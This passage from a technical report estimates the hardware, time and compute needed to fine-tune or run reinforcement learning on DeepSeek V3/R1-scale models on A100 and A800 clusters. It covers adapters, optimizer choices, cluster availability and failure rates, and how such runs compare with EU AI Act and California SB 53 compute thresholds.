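Here $G$ is the number of prompts, $N$ the number of answers per prompt, $PL$ and $SL$ the maximum lengths of prompts and answers, $ND$ the number of processors and $t$ the time for one iteration. Because the formula counts every prompt and answer at its maximum length, the real number of tokens per second was lower. But it can be solved for the time:

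$$t = \frac{384 \times 32 \times 3{,}072}{384 \times T} \approx 390\ \text{to}\ 490\ \text{seconds}$$

The whole run therefore took about 11 to 14 hours, or 4,200 to 5,200 processor-hours. It produced 1.2 million answers, about a quarter as many as R1-Zero's training, and they were much shorter.

The efficiency figures that Zuo and colleagues give for Huawei's 384-processor system imply about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second per processor. If the BF16 rate is half of that, as is usual, one processor does as much arithmetic per second as 2.4 A100s. At that ratio, Feng and colleagues' run would take about a day on 512 A100s.

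Feng and colleagues' system had two advantages over an A100 cluster. Its 49 TB of processor memory was four times what V3's weights, gradients and optimizer states need, and a very fast network joined all the processors. The system could therefore spread each layer's experts over 64 processors during generation. On InfiniBand, that layout would lose more time to traffic between nodes.

Feng and colleagues also found that passing answers and their scores between the stages can slow down a large cluster. Many systems keep this data in one central store. They divided the store among the nodes and let each stage track which samples it needs. When they increased the number of prompts in proportion to the number of nodes, their system kept 81% of ideal throughput on 192 processors. It kept 62% with a central store, and verl kept 40%. A100 owners therefore have reason to doubt that doubling their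 GPUs will halve the time a run takes.

A second recipe for R1 on Huawei hardware, built on verl, reaches 120 tokens per second per card, according to Zeeklog's *cann-recipes-train 仓库深度解读*. That is about half of Feng and colleagues' figure, if tokens are counted the same way in both. Software and settings can therefore matter as much as the choice of chip.

Huawei has also trained its own model of this size, Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30% MFU on about 6,000 Ascend processors during pretraining. Because pretraining involves no generation, this figure is evidence only for the update stage of reinforcement learning.

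One of its methods could help on A100s. Each processor first shares its tokens with its counterparts in three other nodes, and the processors within each node then exchange them in an all-to-all. A token crosses the network three times instead of up to eight. Both steps use standard communication operations, so the method doesn't depend on DeepEP. Huanqiu's *华为揭秘国产算力+国产模型的全流程自主可控训练实践* reports that Huawei later trained this model with reinforcement learning on its 384-processor system.

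### The missing A100 run

**No published reinforcement-learning run of a 600-billion-parameter model on A100s or A800s is known.** Companies may have done such runs without reporting them, particularly in China, which has many A800s.

There are a few signs of preparation for reinforcement learning on A100s. verl's prebuilt software image works only on Hopper GPUs, but its documentation mentions that A100 users may need to reinstall DeepEP. A copy of verl's example scripts on Hugging Face includes one for the 671-billion-parameter model on 80 GB GPUs, which could be A100s, A800s, H100s or H800s. The proposed A100 version of slime uses a 30-billion-parameter model as its example, the same size as the model in DeepSeek's A100 trials.

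A 30-billion-parameter model needs about 540 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer states, so it fits in a single node of 80 GB A100s. Tests at that size can show that the algorithm and software work on A100s, but not how well a cluster performs when the model has to be split across a dozen or more nodes.

### Converting R1-Zero's cost to A100s

The simplest way to convert H800 hours to A100 hours is to scale them by the ratio of peak arithmetic throughput. DeepSeek's H800s were probably close to the H100 in arithmetic throughput and memory bandwidth. An H100's BF16 peak is about 3.2 times an A100's, so R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours would become 321,000 A100 hours, or 26 days on 512 A100s.

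But memory bandwidth usually limits generation, so the two stages need separate factors. If generation takes a share $g$ of the time on H800s, the overall slowdown is

$$s = g \cdot s_{\text{gen}} + (1-g) \cdot s_{\text{update}}$$

DeepSeek doesn't report what share of the step generation took. It was 62% in verl's run and over 70% in the tool-use runs that Jiang and colleagues describe, so 70% is a reasonable assumption.

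The memory bandwidth ratio is only 1.6. But if DeepSeek generated with FP8 weights, an A100 using BF16 has to read twice as many bytes for the same weights, which raises the generation slowdown to 3.3. The slowdown is 1.6 if DeepSeek already generated in BF16, or if reading the attention cache took most of the time.

Updates on A100s are 3.2 times slower than DeepSeek's if DeepSeek ran its updates in BF16. If it used FP8, as it did when it pretrained V3, the factor could be as high as 6.3. FP8 never doubles the speed of the whole update, though, because some of the work stays in higher precision.

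| Case | Generation slowdown | Update slowdown | Overall slowdown | R1-Zero, A100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable: BF16 throughout | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 213,000 |
| Peak arithmetic only | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 321,000 |
| Unfavourable: FP8 throughout | 3.3 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 426,000 |

The next table gives the time in days for three cluster sizes, with the range from the favourable to the unfavourable case in brackets. The times are based on the assumption that speed is proportional to the number of GPUs.

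| A100s | R1-Zero | R1 | All 147,000 H800 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 105 (69–139) | 42 (28–56) | 152 (101–201) |
| 512 | 26 (17–35) | 11 (7–14) | 38 (25–50) |
| 1,024 | 13 (9–17) | 5 (4–7) | 19 (13–25) |

If generation took only half of DeepSeek's time, R1-Zero would take an estimated 20 to 40 days on 512 A100s. The estimates apply equally to the A800.

All these figures assume the network slows an A100 cluster no more than it slowed DeepSeek's. That is plausible if each GPU has its own 200-gigabit network card, but not if the eight GPUs in a node share one.

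#### A check by counting tokens

As a rough check, R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers would contain about 43 billion tokens if they averaged 8,000 tokens each, slightly more than the mathematics and code examples in R1's supervised data.

At that length, an update to V3 takes about 282 billion operations per token, including attention. On 512 A100s at 20% MFU, the updates take 4.4 days, or 5.8 with the extra forward pass through the reference model. Converting by peak arithmetic gives about 8 days for updates, so the two estimates roughly agree.

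The same conversion leaves 18 days for generation. This requires about 53 tokens per second from each A100, or 1,700 from each group of 32 GPUs that holds one copy of the model. The bandwidth estimates for such a group give an upper limit of about 13,000 tokens per second with 500 long answers in progress. Real generation software runs well below that limit, especially while the last answers of a round finish, but the run needs only about an eighth of it. **Four weeks on 512 A100s is therefore a realistic estimate for a run like R1-Zero**, provided the software works at this scale.

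#### Smaller and larger clusters

A cluster of 128 A100s has 10.2 TB of GPU memory, less than V3's weights, gradients and optimizer states need with ordinary AdamW. The cluster would have to keep part of the optimizer in host memory, as both open recipes do at this size. It also has only four generation groups of 32 GPUs, so each group has to generate 2,048 of a round's 8,192 answers. A group has memory for only about 500 answers of 32,768 tokens at once, so if most answers were long, it would have to generate them in several batches. A new answer can start as soon as another finishes, which limits the loss of efficiency.

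On 1,024 A100s, the longest answers become the bottleneck. A group of 32 A100s takes at least 11 minutes to generate an answer of 32,768 tokens and at least 22 minutes to generate one of 65,536. If every round contains one answer that reaches the length limit, R1-Zero's 650 rounds need at least 6 days of generation, no matter how many groups share the work. The favourable estimate of 9 days allows less than 5 days for generation, so it is too low for a run that waits for every answer to finish.

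The owner can get around this limit by spreading each copy of the model over more GPUs, so that reading the weights takes less time per token. V3's prediction module and asynchronous training would also help.

#### Longer answers

The compute needed to update on an answer grows faster than the answer's length. If the average length doubles from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, each update takes 2.4 times as much arithmetic per answer, including attention.

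Doubling the length of answers at least doubles generation time. It can quadruple the time once attention caches fill the GPUs' memory, because the GPUs can then work on only half as many answers at once. On 512 A100s, each group of GPUs handles 512 answers per round, which is about as many as it can hold if they all reach 32,768 tokens. Longer answers would therefore soon cause this larger slowdown.

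When generation takes 70% of the time, doubling the answer length makes a run 2.1 to 3.5 times as long. Starting from the conversion by peak arithmetic, the R1-Zero run would then take seven months to a year on 128 A100s, 8 to 13 weeks on 512, and 4 to 7 weeks on 1,024. Computing time therefore limits reinforcement learning with long reasoning much more than supervised fine-tuning, where even 64 A100s finish a pass in days.

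### Recipes for larger models in 2026

There are now open recipes for DeepSeek-V4, but none for A100s. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* describes support for both V4 models in Miles, an open-source reinforcement-learning framework, from the day of their release in April 2026. Miles uses LMSYS's SGLang program for generation.

The reported run used the smaller V4-Flash, with 285 billion parameters, on 32 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. Answers had at most 4,096 tokens, and Miles generated them in FP8 and trained the model in BF16. Rewards and AIME scores rose throughout the run. The run is evidence that the software works for reinforcement learning on a model less than half the size of V3, but not that it works on the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro.

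V4 adds a source of mismatch between training and generation, because some of its attention layers select which compressed blocks of earlier text to use. Miles can replay these selections in training, as router replay does for experts, but LMSYS calls this experimental. To keep training stable, the developers froze several parts of the model, including the gating step that picks experts, so this is not strictly full-parameter training. They also made some calculations exactly repeatable, which reduced throughput by 10% to 15%.

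The obstacle to training V4-Flash on A100s is software rather than memory. At 18 bytes per parameter, the model needs 5.1 TB, which fits on 65 GPUs of 80 GB, not counting activations. But Miles supports only Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations and AMD and Ascend processors, not the A100's Ampere generation. An A100 owner would have to adapt the code for V4's new attention design to run on Ampere.

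V4-Pro would also need much more hardware. Its weights take 3.2 TB in BF16, so one generation copy requires at least six nodes of 80 GB A100s, twice as many as V3. The full-parameter V4-Pro run in *SLAI T-Rex* did not use reinforcement learning.

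## What full-parameter training gains over adapters

The node counts so far are for full-parameter training, which can change every weight. Training an adapter takes a small fraction of that hardware, so the extra nodes are needed only for goals that an adapter can't reach.

### What an adapter costs at 671 billion parameters

LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only the thin matrices $B$ and $A$. $B$ starts at zero, so training starts from the original model. At rank 16, the adapter for each of V3's 14,848 routed experts has 442,368 parameters, for a total of 6.6 billion. Adapters for the rest of the model add about 0.1 billion, bringing the total to 6.7 billion, or 1% of V3's parameter count.

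At 18 bytes per parameter, the adapter's weights, gradients and optimizer states take 0.12 TB. The frozen weights still take 1.34 TB in BF16, because the forward and backward passes both multiply by them. The total is 1.5 TB, compared with 12.1 TB for full-parameter training.

An adapter saves much less computing time than memory. As Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* explains, full training does three multiplications of equal size for each weight matrix: one in the forward pass, one for the gradient of the input and one for the gradient of the weights. LoRA replaces the third with much smaller multiplications, so it needs slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full training, or about three quarters when both use full recomputation.

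Three public recipes illustrate the hardware requirements. HPC-AI Tech's *Shocking Release! DeepSeek 671B Fine-Tuning Guide Revealed* (2025) trains a rank-8 adapter on 24 H100s with BF16 weights. It uses three pipeline stages and eight-way expert parallelism, so each node can hold all the experts for its layers and little data has to move between nodes. The frozen weights take 56 GB per GPU, so they would also fit on three nodes of 80 GB A100s. However, the example command limits training texts to 256 tokens, and training on reasoning chains would need much more activation memory.

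HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Customize DeepSeek-R1 671b model using Amazon SageMaker HyperPod recipes* describes an Amazon recipe for 16 H100s and texts of 8,000 tokens. The recipe uses QLoRA, which stores the frozen weights in four bits. At that precision, V3 takes about 0.35 TB, so a single node of 80 GB A100s could in principle hold the model and a rank-16 adapter, leaving about 20 GB per GPU for activations.

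The smallest setup, described in KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration*, uses only two GPUs. These RTX 4090 cards, with 48 GB each, handle the attention layers, while the server's CPUs process the experts, which are held in 1.2 to 1.3 TB of host memory. This trains an adapter for V3 at 40 tokens per second. At that speed, one pass through R1's supervised data would take more than three years. Even R1 1776's data, at the lower estimate of 57 million tokens, would take 16 days, so the setup suits datasets of a few thousand short examples.

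Adapters also simplify reinforcement learning. The trainer can send the generation servers just the adapter, which is 13 GB at rank 16, instead of 1.34 TB of full weights. The reference model needs no separate copy, because switching the adapter off gives the original model. *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimum of 288 A100s of 80 GB for full-parameter reinforcement learning on Kimi K2, with 256 for training and 32 for generation, without offloading and with a context of 4,000 tokens. This is a stated requirement, not a reported run, but it agrees with the byte counts used here. At 18 bytes per parameter, K2's 1.04 trillion parameters need 18.7 TB, and the 256 training A100s have 20.5 TB.

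### Where adapters keep up

Thinking Machines Lab compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full-parameter training on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The team searched for the best learning rate in each case, which matters because the best rate for adapters was about ten times that for full training. In supervised fine-tuning on one instruction dataset and one reasoning dataset, high-rank adapters learned about as much per step as full training. Low-rank adapters followed the same curve at first and then fell behind, and the higher the rank, the later this happened.

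In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, adapters matched full training even at rank 1. They reached the same peak reward on Llama-3.1-8B, and a longer run on Qwen3-8B gave nearly identical learning curves. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* also found that adapters matched full training on small datasets, in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning gives the model very little information per answer. An answer may have thousands of tokens, but the algorithm learns only whether the answer scored well, which is about one bit. One experiment used 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, or about 320,000 bits, far fewer than the 3 million parameters in a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B. R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers would supply about 5.3 million bits, again far fewer than the 420 million parameters in a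 rank-1 adapter for V3. Thinking Machines Lab therefore predicts that an adapter could reproduce R1-Zero's results, although this extrapolates from models of about 8 billion parameters.

Later runs on much larger models fit the prediction but don't really test it. KrASIA's *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1* relays the company Mind Lab's claim that it trained Kimi K2 this way on 64 H800s in December 2025 and came close to full-parameter results with about 10% of the resources. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports a 12-hour run on 64 GB300s in which an adapter on K3's original 4-bit weights raised its AIME 2024 score from 43.3% to 76.7%. The starting score is surprisingly low for such a strong model, so the test probably limited answer length, and part of the gain may come from K3 learning to finish within the limit. xyzlabs's *Orbit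 Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models*, also a second-hand report, describes reinforcement learning on trillion-parameter models with just eight B200s.

Some developers evidently still find full-parameter reinforcement learning worth the extra memory. Applied Compute describes a setup for K3 that keeps 32-bit master weights, 32-bit gradients and two BF16 averages in host memory. That takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 34 TB if it covers the whole model. Training an adapter would not need that much.

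In an MoE model, the adapter has to cover the experts. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, trained adapters of similar size on three models of 20 to 30 billion parameters, using a mathematics task and a task of classifying what users want. Adapters on the experts alone averaged 68.6%, and adapters on attention alone averaged 61.7%. The attention-only adapters also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 10.4 points, compared with 3.3 for the expert-only ones. When each expert matrix got its own adapter, rank 1 scored 68.5% and rank 2 only slightly more. These tests compared adapters only with one another, so they don't show what full training would add, but they are evidence against KTransformers' setup, which attaches its adapter to the attention matrices.

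### Where full training pulls ahead

Adapters do worse than full-parameter training when there is a lot to learn. Thinking Machines Lab says researchers agree that adapters underperform in settings that resemble pretraining, and cites the 2024 paper *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by Biderman and colleagues. In the lab's own experiments, an adapter with too little capacity for its dataset kept improving, but more slowly than full-parameter training.

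The same article gives two rules of thumb: neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorizing a dataset takes about 1 bit per token. A rank-16 adapter for V3 has 6.7 billion parameters, so by these rules it could memorize at most about 13 billion tokens.

| Dataset | Tokens | Share of a rank-16 adapter's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| R1 1776, upper estimate | 0.2 billion | 2% |
| MAI-DS-R1, upper estimate | 2.5 billion | 19% |
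| R1's supervised data | 4.3 billion | 32% |
| Continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens | 100 billion | 750% |

The limit could easily be several times too high or too low. The 2-bit figure comes from synthetic data and very long training, and parameters in rarely chosen experts will store less. On the other hand, useful learning requires less than memorizing every token. Raising the rank to 128 would increase the limit to about 107 billion tokens and the memory needed to 2.3 TB, still only a fifth of what full training takes.

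On 10,000 reasoning examples, adapters also fell further behind full training as the batch size grew, and a higher rank didn't help. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches. An adapter for V3 fits on so few nodes that it doesn't need offloading or long pipelines, which work best with large batches.

There is little evidence at this scale on how well fine-tuning teaches new knowledge. KVCache-AI trained an adapter for V3 on African medical exam questions, which raised its multiple-choice accuracy from 58% to 79%. But the smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite started at 6%, well below what guessing would normally score, probably because it wasn't answering in the expected format. Part of V3's gain may therefore also come from learning the format. The full-parameter run on V4-Pro included training on operations research documents, but this stage added only 0.6 points to its average score.

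### Reinforcement learning changes few weights

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Only 5% to 30% of the weights had changed by more than 0.00001. In R1-Zero, 14% had changed, or about 94 billion weights. Supervised fine-tuning typically changed 85% to 94%.

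They then repeated two smaller training runs, allowing only the weights that had changed the first time to change again. The resulting models matched or beat the originals on the tests, and over 90% of their weights came out the same. If someone knew in advance which 94 billion weights would change in R1-Zero, training would need gradients and optimizer states only for those. Total memory would be about 2.8 TB, or 36 A100s with 80 GB each.

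However, nobody knows in advance which weights will change. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance, so a list from a cheaper trial run would miss many of the weights that change in the full run. The changed weights are also scattered across nearly all matrices, so a developer couldn't simply freeze one block of the model.

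A weight that appears unchanged in BF16 may have received many updates. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* found that about 99% of weights have a non-zero gradient at each step. Most of the updates are too small to show up in BF16, but the 32-bit master copy still records them, so an ordinary optimizer needs its full memory. Rounding may not fully explain why so many weights appear unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning also tends to avoid changing the weights that matter most to a matrix's strongest directions, and that BF16 only makes this pattern easier to see.

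The changes are sparse but not low-rank, and together they span more than 99% of the possible directions in the models tested. LoRA at rank 1 can change each matrix in only one direction, yet it did as well in the experiments above, so very different changes to the weights can evidently produce equally good models.

A simpler optimizer offers a more practical saving. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts the gradient times a learning rate and stores no averages:

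$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,G_t$$

SGD usually trains language models poorly, but in *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that it matched AdamW in reinforcement learning on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0% on six tests with SGD and 69.5% with AdamW. They suggest two reasons. Gradient sizes vary much less between weights than in supervised fine-tuning, so Adam's separate step size for each weight helps less. Successive gradients also point in almost unrelated directions, so an average of past gradients is a poor predictor of the next one.

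With a 32-bit master copy, SGD needs 8 to 10 bytes per parameter, which would bring full-parameter reinforcement learning on V3 down to 9 to 11 nodes without offloading. However, the tests used dense models. In an MoE model, some experts receive far more tokens than others, so gradient sizes may differ more between experts, and Adam's per-parameter step sizes may matter again.

### Training without backpropagation

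Two related methods change every weight with little more memory than generation needs. Zeroth-order training estimates a gradient from the loss alone. It shifts all weights slightly in a random direction $\varepsilon$, then in the opposite direction, and compares the results:

$$\hat G = \frac{L(W+\sigma\varepsilon) - L(W-\sigma\varepsilon)}{2\sigma}\,\varepsilon$$

Evolution strategies try many random directions and score the model's answers after each shift. With $N$ shifted models, normalized scores $Z_n$ and a learning rate $\alpha$, the update is

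$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Directions count positively if they raised the score and negatively if they lowered it. The method has no backward pass, so the GPUs don't store gradients, optimizer states or the activations a backward pass would need. They don't store the random directions either, because a random number generator can recreate each one from a short seed.

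In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied this to seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 8.1% to 61.2%, compared with 51.3% for the best GRPO run, and Qwen-2.5-7B reached 66.8%, compared with 55.1% for PPO. They needed only 30 shifted models per update, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. They describe MeZO, an earlier zeroth-order method, as saving much memory but performing no better than other methods.

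For V3, the GPUs would need room for one copy of the model for generation, or about four nodes, but each update would require a lot of generation. Suppose each shifted model answers 200 questions with 2,000 tokens each. At 21 milliseconds per token, this takes at least 42 seconds on four A100 nodes, so 30 shifted models take at least 21 minutes per update. With answers of 32,768 tokens, an update takes almost six hours. More groups of four nodes would speed this up almost in proportion. The groups would only have to exchange seeds and scores, so they could be in different cities with ordinary internet connections.

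Results from one puzzle task on small models are weak evidence for a model 80 times as large. Small updates would probably also require a 32-bit master copy of the weights, which takes 2.7 TB of host memory per group.

### Which aims need the larger clusters

For each method, the table gives the memory needed for V3, excluding activations and the attention cache, and the largest model in the evidence.

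| Method | Memory | 80 GB GPUs, at least | Largest model in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, AdamW | 9.4–12.1 TB | 118–151 | 1.6 trillion parameters |
| All weights, SGD (reinforcement learning only) | 5.4–6.7 TB | 68–84 | 8 billion |
| Rank-16 adapter, BF16 weights | 1.5 TB | 19 | 671 billion |
| All weights, evolution strategies | 1.3 TB | 17 | 8 billion |
| Rank-16 adapter, 4-bit weights | 0.5 TB | 6 | 2.8 trillion |

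Changing how a model answers on certain topics, as Perplexity and Microsoft did, probably doesn't require full-parameter training. Their datasets are well within an adapter's estimated capacity, and three A100 nodes would be enough to hold the model. The same is probably true of reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, although generating long answers in reasonable time would still take many GPUs.

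The case for updating every weight is strongest for continued pretraining, where one would want a larger cluster than memory alone requires. HKU SPACE AI Hub gives the example of training R1 on another trillion tokens of Hindi. At 20% MFU, 19 A100 nodes, the fewest that can hold V3's training state, would take about nine months for the trillion tokens and almost four weeks for 100 billion.

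## Which A100 and A800 clusters exist, and which rules would register such a run

Full-parameter training of V3 takes about 64 to 512 A100s, depending on the task and the nodes' host memory. Nobody appears to have published a count of A100 or A800 clusters of that size, so any rough estimate has to rely on chip production figures and the clusters that owners have described.

### How many clusters there are

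The research group Epoch AI has collected data on more than 500 GPU clusters. According to its *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), a cluster qualified for inclusion if it had at least 1% of the performance of the largest cluster known when it opened. For clusters opened after 2024, the minimum is 1,000 H100s, equal to about 3,200 A100s in BF16 arithmetic. A cluster of 512 A100s is far below that, though it might have met the lower minimum of earlier years. Epoch AI names the chip in only 59% of its records, so some of the included clusters can't be sorted by chip type.

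*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper based on this dataset, estimates that Nvidia made 1.5 to 3 million A100s. The dataset accounts for 234,000 of them. According to the paper, the vast majority of AI chips are probably in clusters large enough to qualify. If only half of all A100s were in such clusters, and the clusters averaged 5,000 GPUs, which is a guess, there would be 150 to 300 such clusters. The number of clusters with at least 512 A100s is therefore probably in the hundreds. Smaller clusters could be more numerous, but nobody has tried to count them.

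The table shows some documented examples. Slingshot and Omni-Path are alternatives to InfiniBand.

| Cluster | A100s | Memory per GPU | Network per node | Network per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta RSC-1 | 16,000 | 80 GB | 1,600 Gb/s InfiniBand, 8 GPUs | 200 Gb/s |
| Leonardo (Italy) | about 13,800 | 64 GB | 400 Gb/s InfiniBand, 4 GPUs | 100 Gb/s |
| DeepSeek Fire-Flyer 2 | about 10,000 | 40 GB | 200 Gb/s InfiniBand, 8 GPUs | 25 Gb/s |
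| Meta RSC-2 | 8,000 | 80 GB | same design as RSC-1 | 200 Gb/s |
| Perlmutter (US) | about 7,200 | mostly 40 GB | 800 Gb/s Slingshot, 4 GPUs | 200 Gb/s |
| BigScience's cluster for BLOOM | 384 | 80 GB | 400 Gb/s Omni-Path, 8 GPUs | 50 Gb/s |

*Power & grid demand*, a page that reproduces Epoch AI's data, also lists an Oracle cluster of 10,332 A100s, but Oracle connects its GPUs with a fast form of Ethernet.

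Large clusters also run many jobs of the size V3 needs. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) reports that jobs with at least 256 GPUs used more than 66% of the GPU time on Meta's RSC-1 and 52% on RSC-2. A month-long run on 512 GPUs would use about 3% of RSC-1.

### A800 sales to China

The only direct figure for the A800 comes from the Financial Times, which reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, for delivery that year. Yicai Global's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* relays this report and adds that the Chinese groups had bought another $4 billion of GPUs for 2024. These figures are for orders, not deliveries, and the US extended its export controls to the A800 in October 2023, before the second batch was due.

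*Trends in AI Supercomputers* converts the $5 billion into at least 200,000 A800s and H800s, assuming an average price of $25,000. But the first order works out at $10,000 per A800, so the total depends heavily on how many of the chips were H800s. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* (2023) also combines two kinds of chip, giving a total of about 100,000 A100s and H800s for ByteDance alone.

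If all four companies received their A800s, the 100,000 chips would be enough for 195 clusters of 512. Hardly any of these clusters are publicly documented. Epoch AI's data includes about 2,000 A800s and H800s combined, which is roughly the number of chips in DeepSeek's H800 cluster alone, so it may not include any A800 clusters. Chinese owners have published less about their systems since the US began to sanction supercomputing centres.

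### Chips sold and chips still in working clusters

Production and sales figures overstate the number of usable clusters. Some buyers installed their GPUs in separate servers for running models, without a fast network between them. They could add one later, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the cost of upgrading a cluster's network at 10% to 20% of the total. Owners have also scrapped, resold or split up some of the older servers. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's data-centre GPUs last three to six years. The first A100s are now six years old and most A800s about three, so some A100 clusters have probably closed already, and many others are near the end of that range.

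### Failures during a long run

Kokolis and colleagues analysed 11 months of failures on Meta's two clusters, covering more than 150 million A100 GPU-hours. A failed node stops the whole job, so larger jobs fail more often. For $N$ nodes and a failure rate $r$ per node and day, the average time between failures is

$$\text{MTTF} = \frac{1}{N \cdot r}$$

The table applies their rates to 64 nodes, or 512 A100s.

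| Rate | Failures per 1,000 node-days | Average time between failures | Failures in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC-2, average | 2.34 | 6.7 days | 4 or 5 |
| RSC-1, average | 6.50 | 2.4 days | 12 or 13 |
| RSC-1, worst period | 17.5 | 21 hours | 34 |

They also report an average of 7.9 hours between failures for 1,024-GPU jobs, which would mean about 45 failures a month on 512 GPUs. But their failure rate for RSC-1 implies 29 hours for 1,024 GPUs. Their projection of 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs is consistent with that rate, so the table is probably the better guide.

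After a failure, the run has to repeat the work done since its last checkpoint. Frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work but cost time themselves. If saving takes time $w$, the best interval is approximately

$$\Delta t = \sqrt{\frac{2w}{N \cdot r}}$$

Meta's jobs took about five minutes to save a checkpoint. Saving V3's 8 TB checkpoints that quickly would require storage that accepts 27 GB per second. With five-minute saves and RSC-1's average failure rate, the best interval between checkpoints on 64 nodes would be about three hours. By Kokolis and colleagues' formula, saving, restarting and repeating lost work would then take about 6% of the time if each restart took 20 minutes, which would add about two days to a four-week run. At 2 GB per second, each checkpoint would take 67 minutes to save, and the share of time lost would rise to 18%.

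Meta can also restart a job on other nodes, while an owner with exactly 64 nodes has to wait for a repair. **Failures make a month-long run on 512 A100s slower, but they are unlikely to prevent it.**

These measurements are weak evidence about ageing. The peaks on RSC-1 came from a driver bug, a new health check and faulty network links on a few nodes, rather than from gradual wear. The measurements also date from 2023 and 2024, and the hardware is now more than two years older.

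### How large the runs are in operations

Most AI laws that refer to computing power count the operations used in training. V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took far fewer. If R1-Zero's answers contained 43 billion tokens, its reinforcement learning took about 2 × 10²² operations: 1.2 × 10²² for the updates, 0.4 × 10²² for generating the answers, and 0.4 × 10²² for running the reference model.

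The estimate for R1 in the table assumes the same number of operations per GPU-hour as for R1-Zero.

| Run or threshold | Operations | Relative to V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DS-R1, one pass, upper estimate | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 0.02% |
| R1's supervised data, one pass | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.03% |
| R1's reinforcement learning | 0.8 × 10²² | 0.25% |
| R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | 2 × 10²² | 0.6% |
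| Continued pretraining on a trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10²³ | 7% |
| EU guideline for modified models | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 30 times |

The average answer length is a guess, but DeepSeek's 147,000 GPU-hours set an upper limit on the compute. Even if its H800s had run at the H100's peak FP8 rate the whole time, they would have done 1.05 × 10²⁴ operations, just under a third of V3's pretraining compute.

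### The EU's one-third guideline

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) say that someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

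For V3, that is 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take 512 A100s about 13 months at 20% MFU, or RSC-1's 16,000 A100s about 13 days. None of the fine-tuning or reinforcement-learning runs in the table used close to that many operations.

If the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold for a model without systemic risk at a third of 10²³ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²². This is only 1.7 times the estimate for R1-Zero and well below the compute needed for a trillion tokens of continued pretraining. But DeepSeek has published enough about V3 to estimate its compute, so the higher threshold applies.

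What counts as training compute also varies. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the weights, which would leave out most of the computation used to generate answers. For models with systemic risk, it also counts computation used to generate non-public synthetic data, including discarded samples. In both cases, it excludes training reward models and recomputing activations.

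The Commission argues that a modification this large can be expected to change a model in ways its original provider couldn't foresee. It prefers a relative threshold because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

R1-Zero improved greatly in mathematics using less than 1% of V3's pretraining compute, which makes it a strong counterexample to the idea that compute measures how much a model has changed. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle treat a smaller modification as significant. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page states that the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide its enforcement, and its enforcement powers began in August 2026. The thresholds may also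 change, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note lists a review of them among the year's priorities.

When a modifier does become a provider, its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification. If the original model was classified as posing systemic risk, the modifier also has to notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks.

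### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. V3's training and all of R1's together come to about 3% of the threshold.

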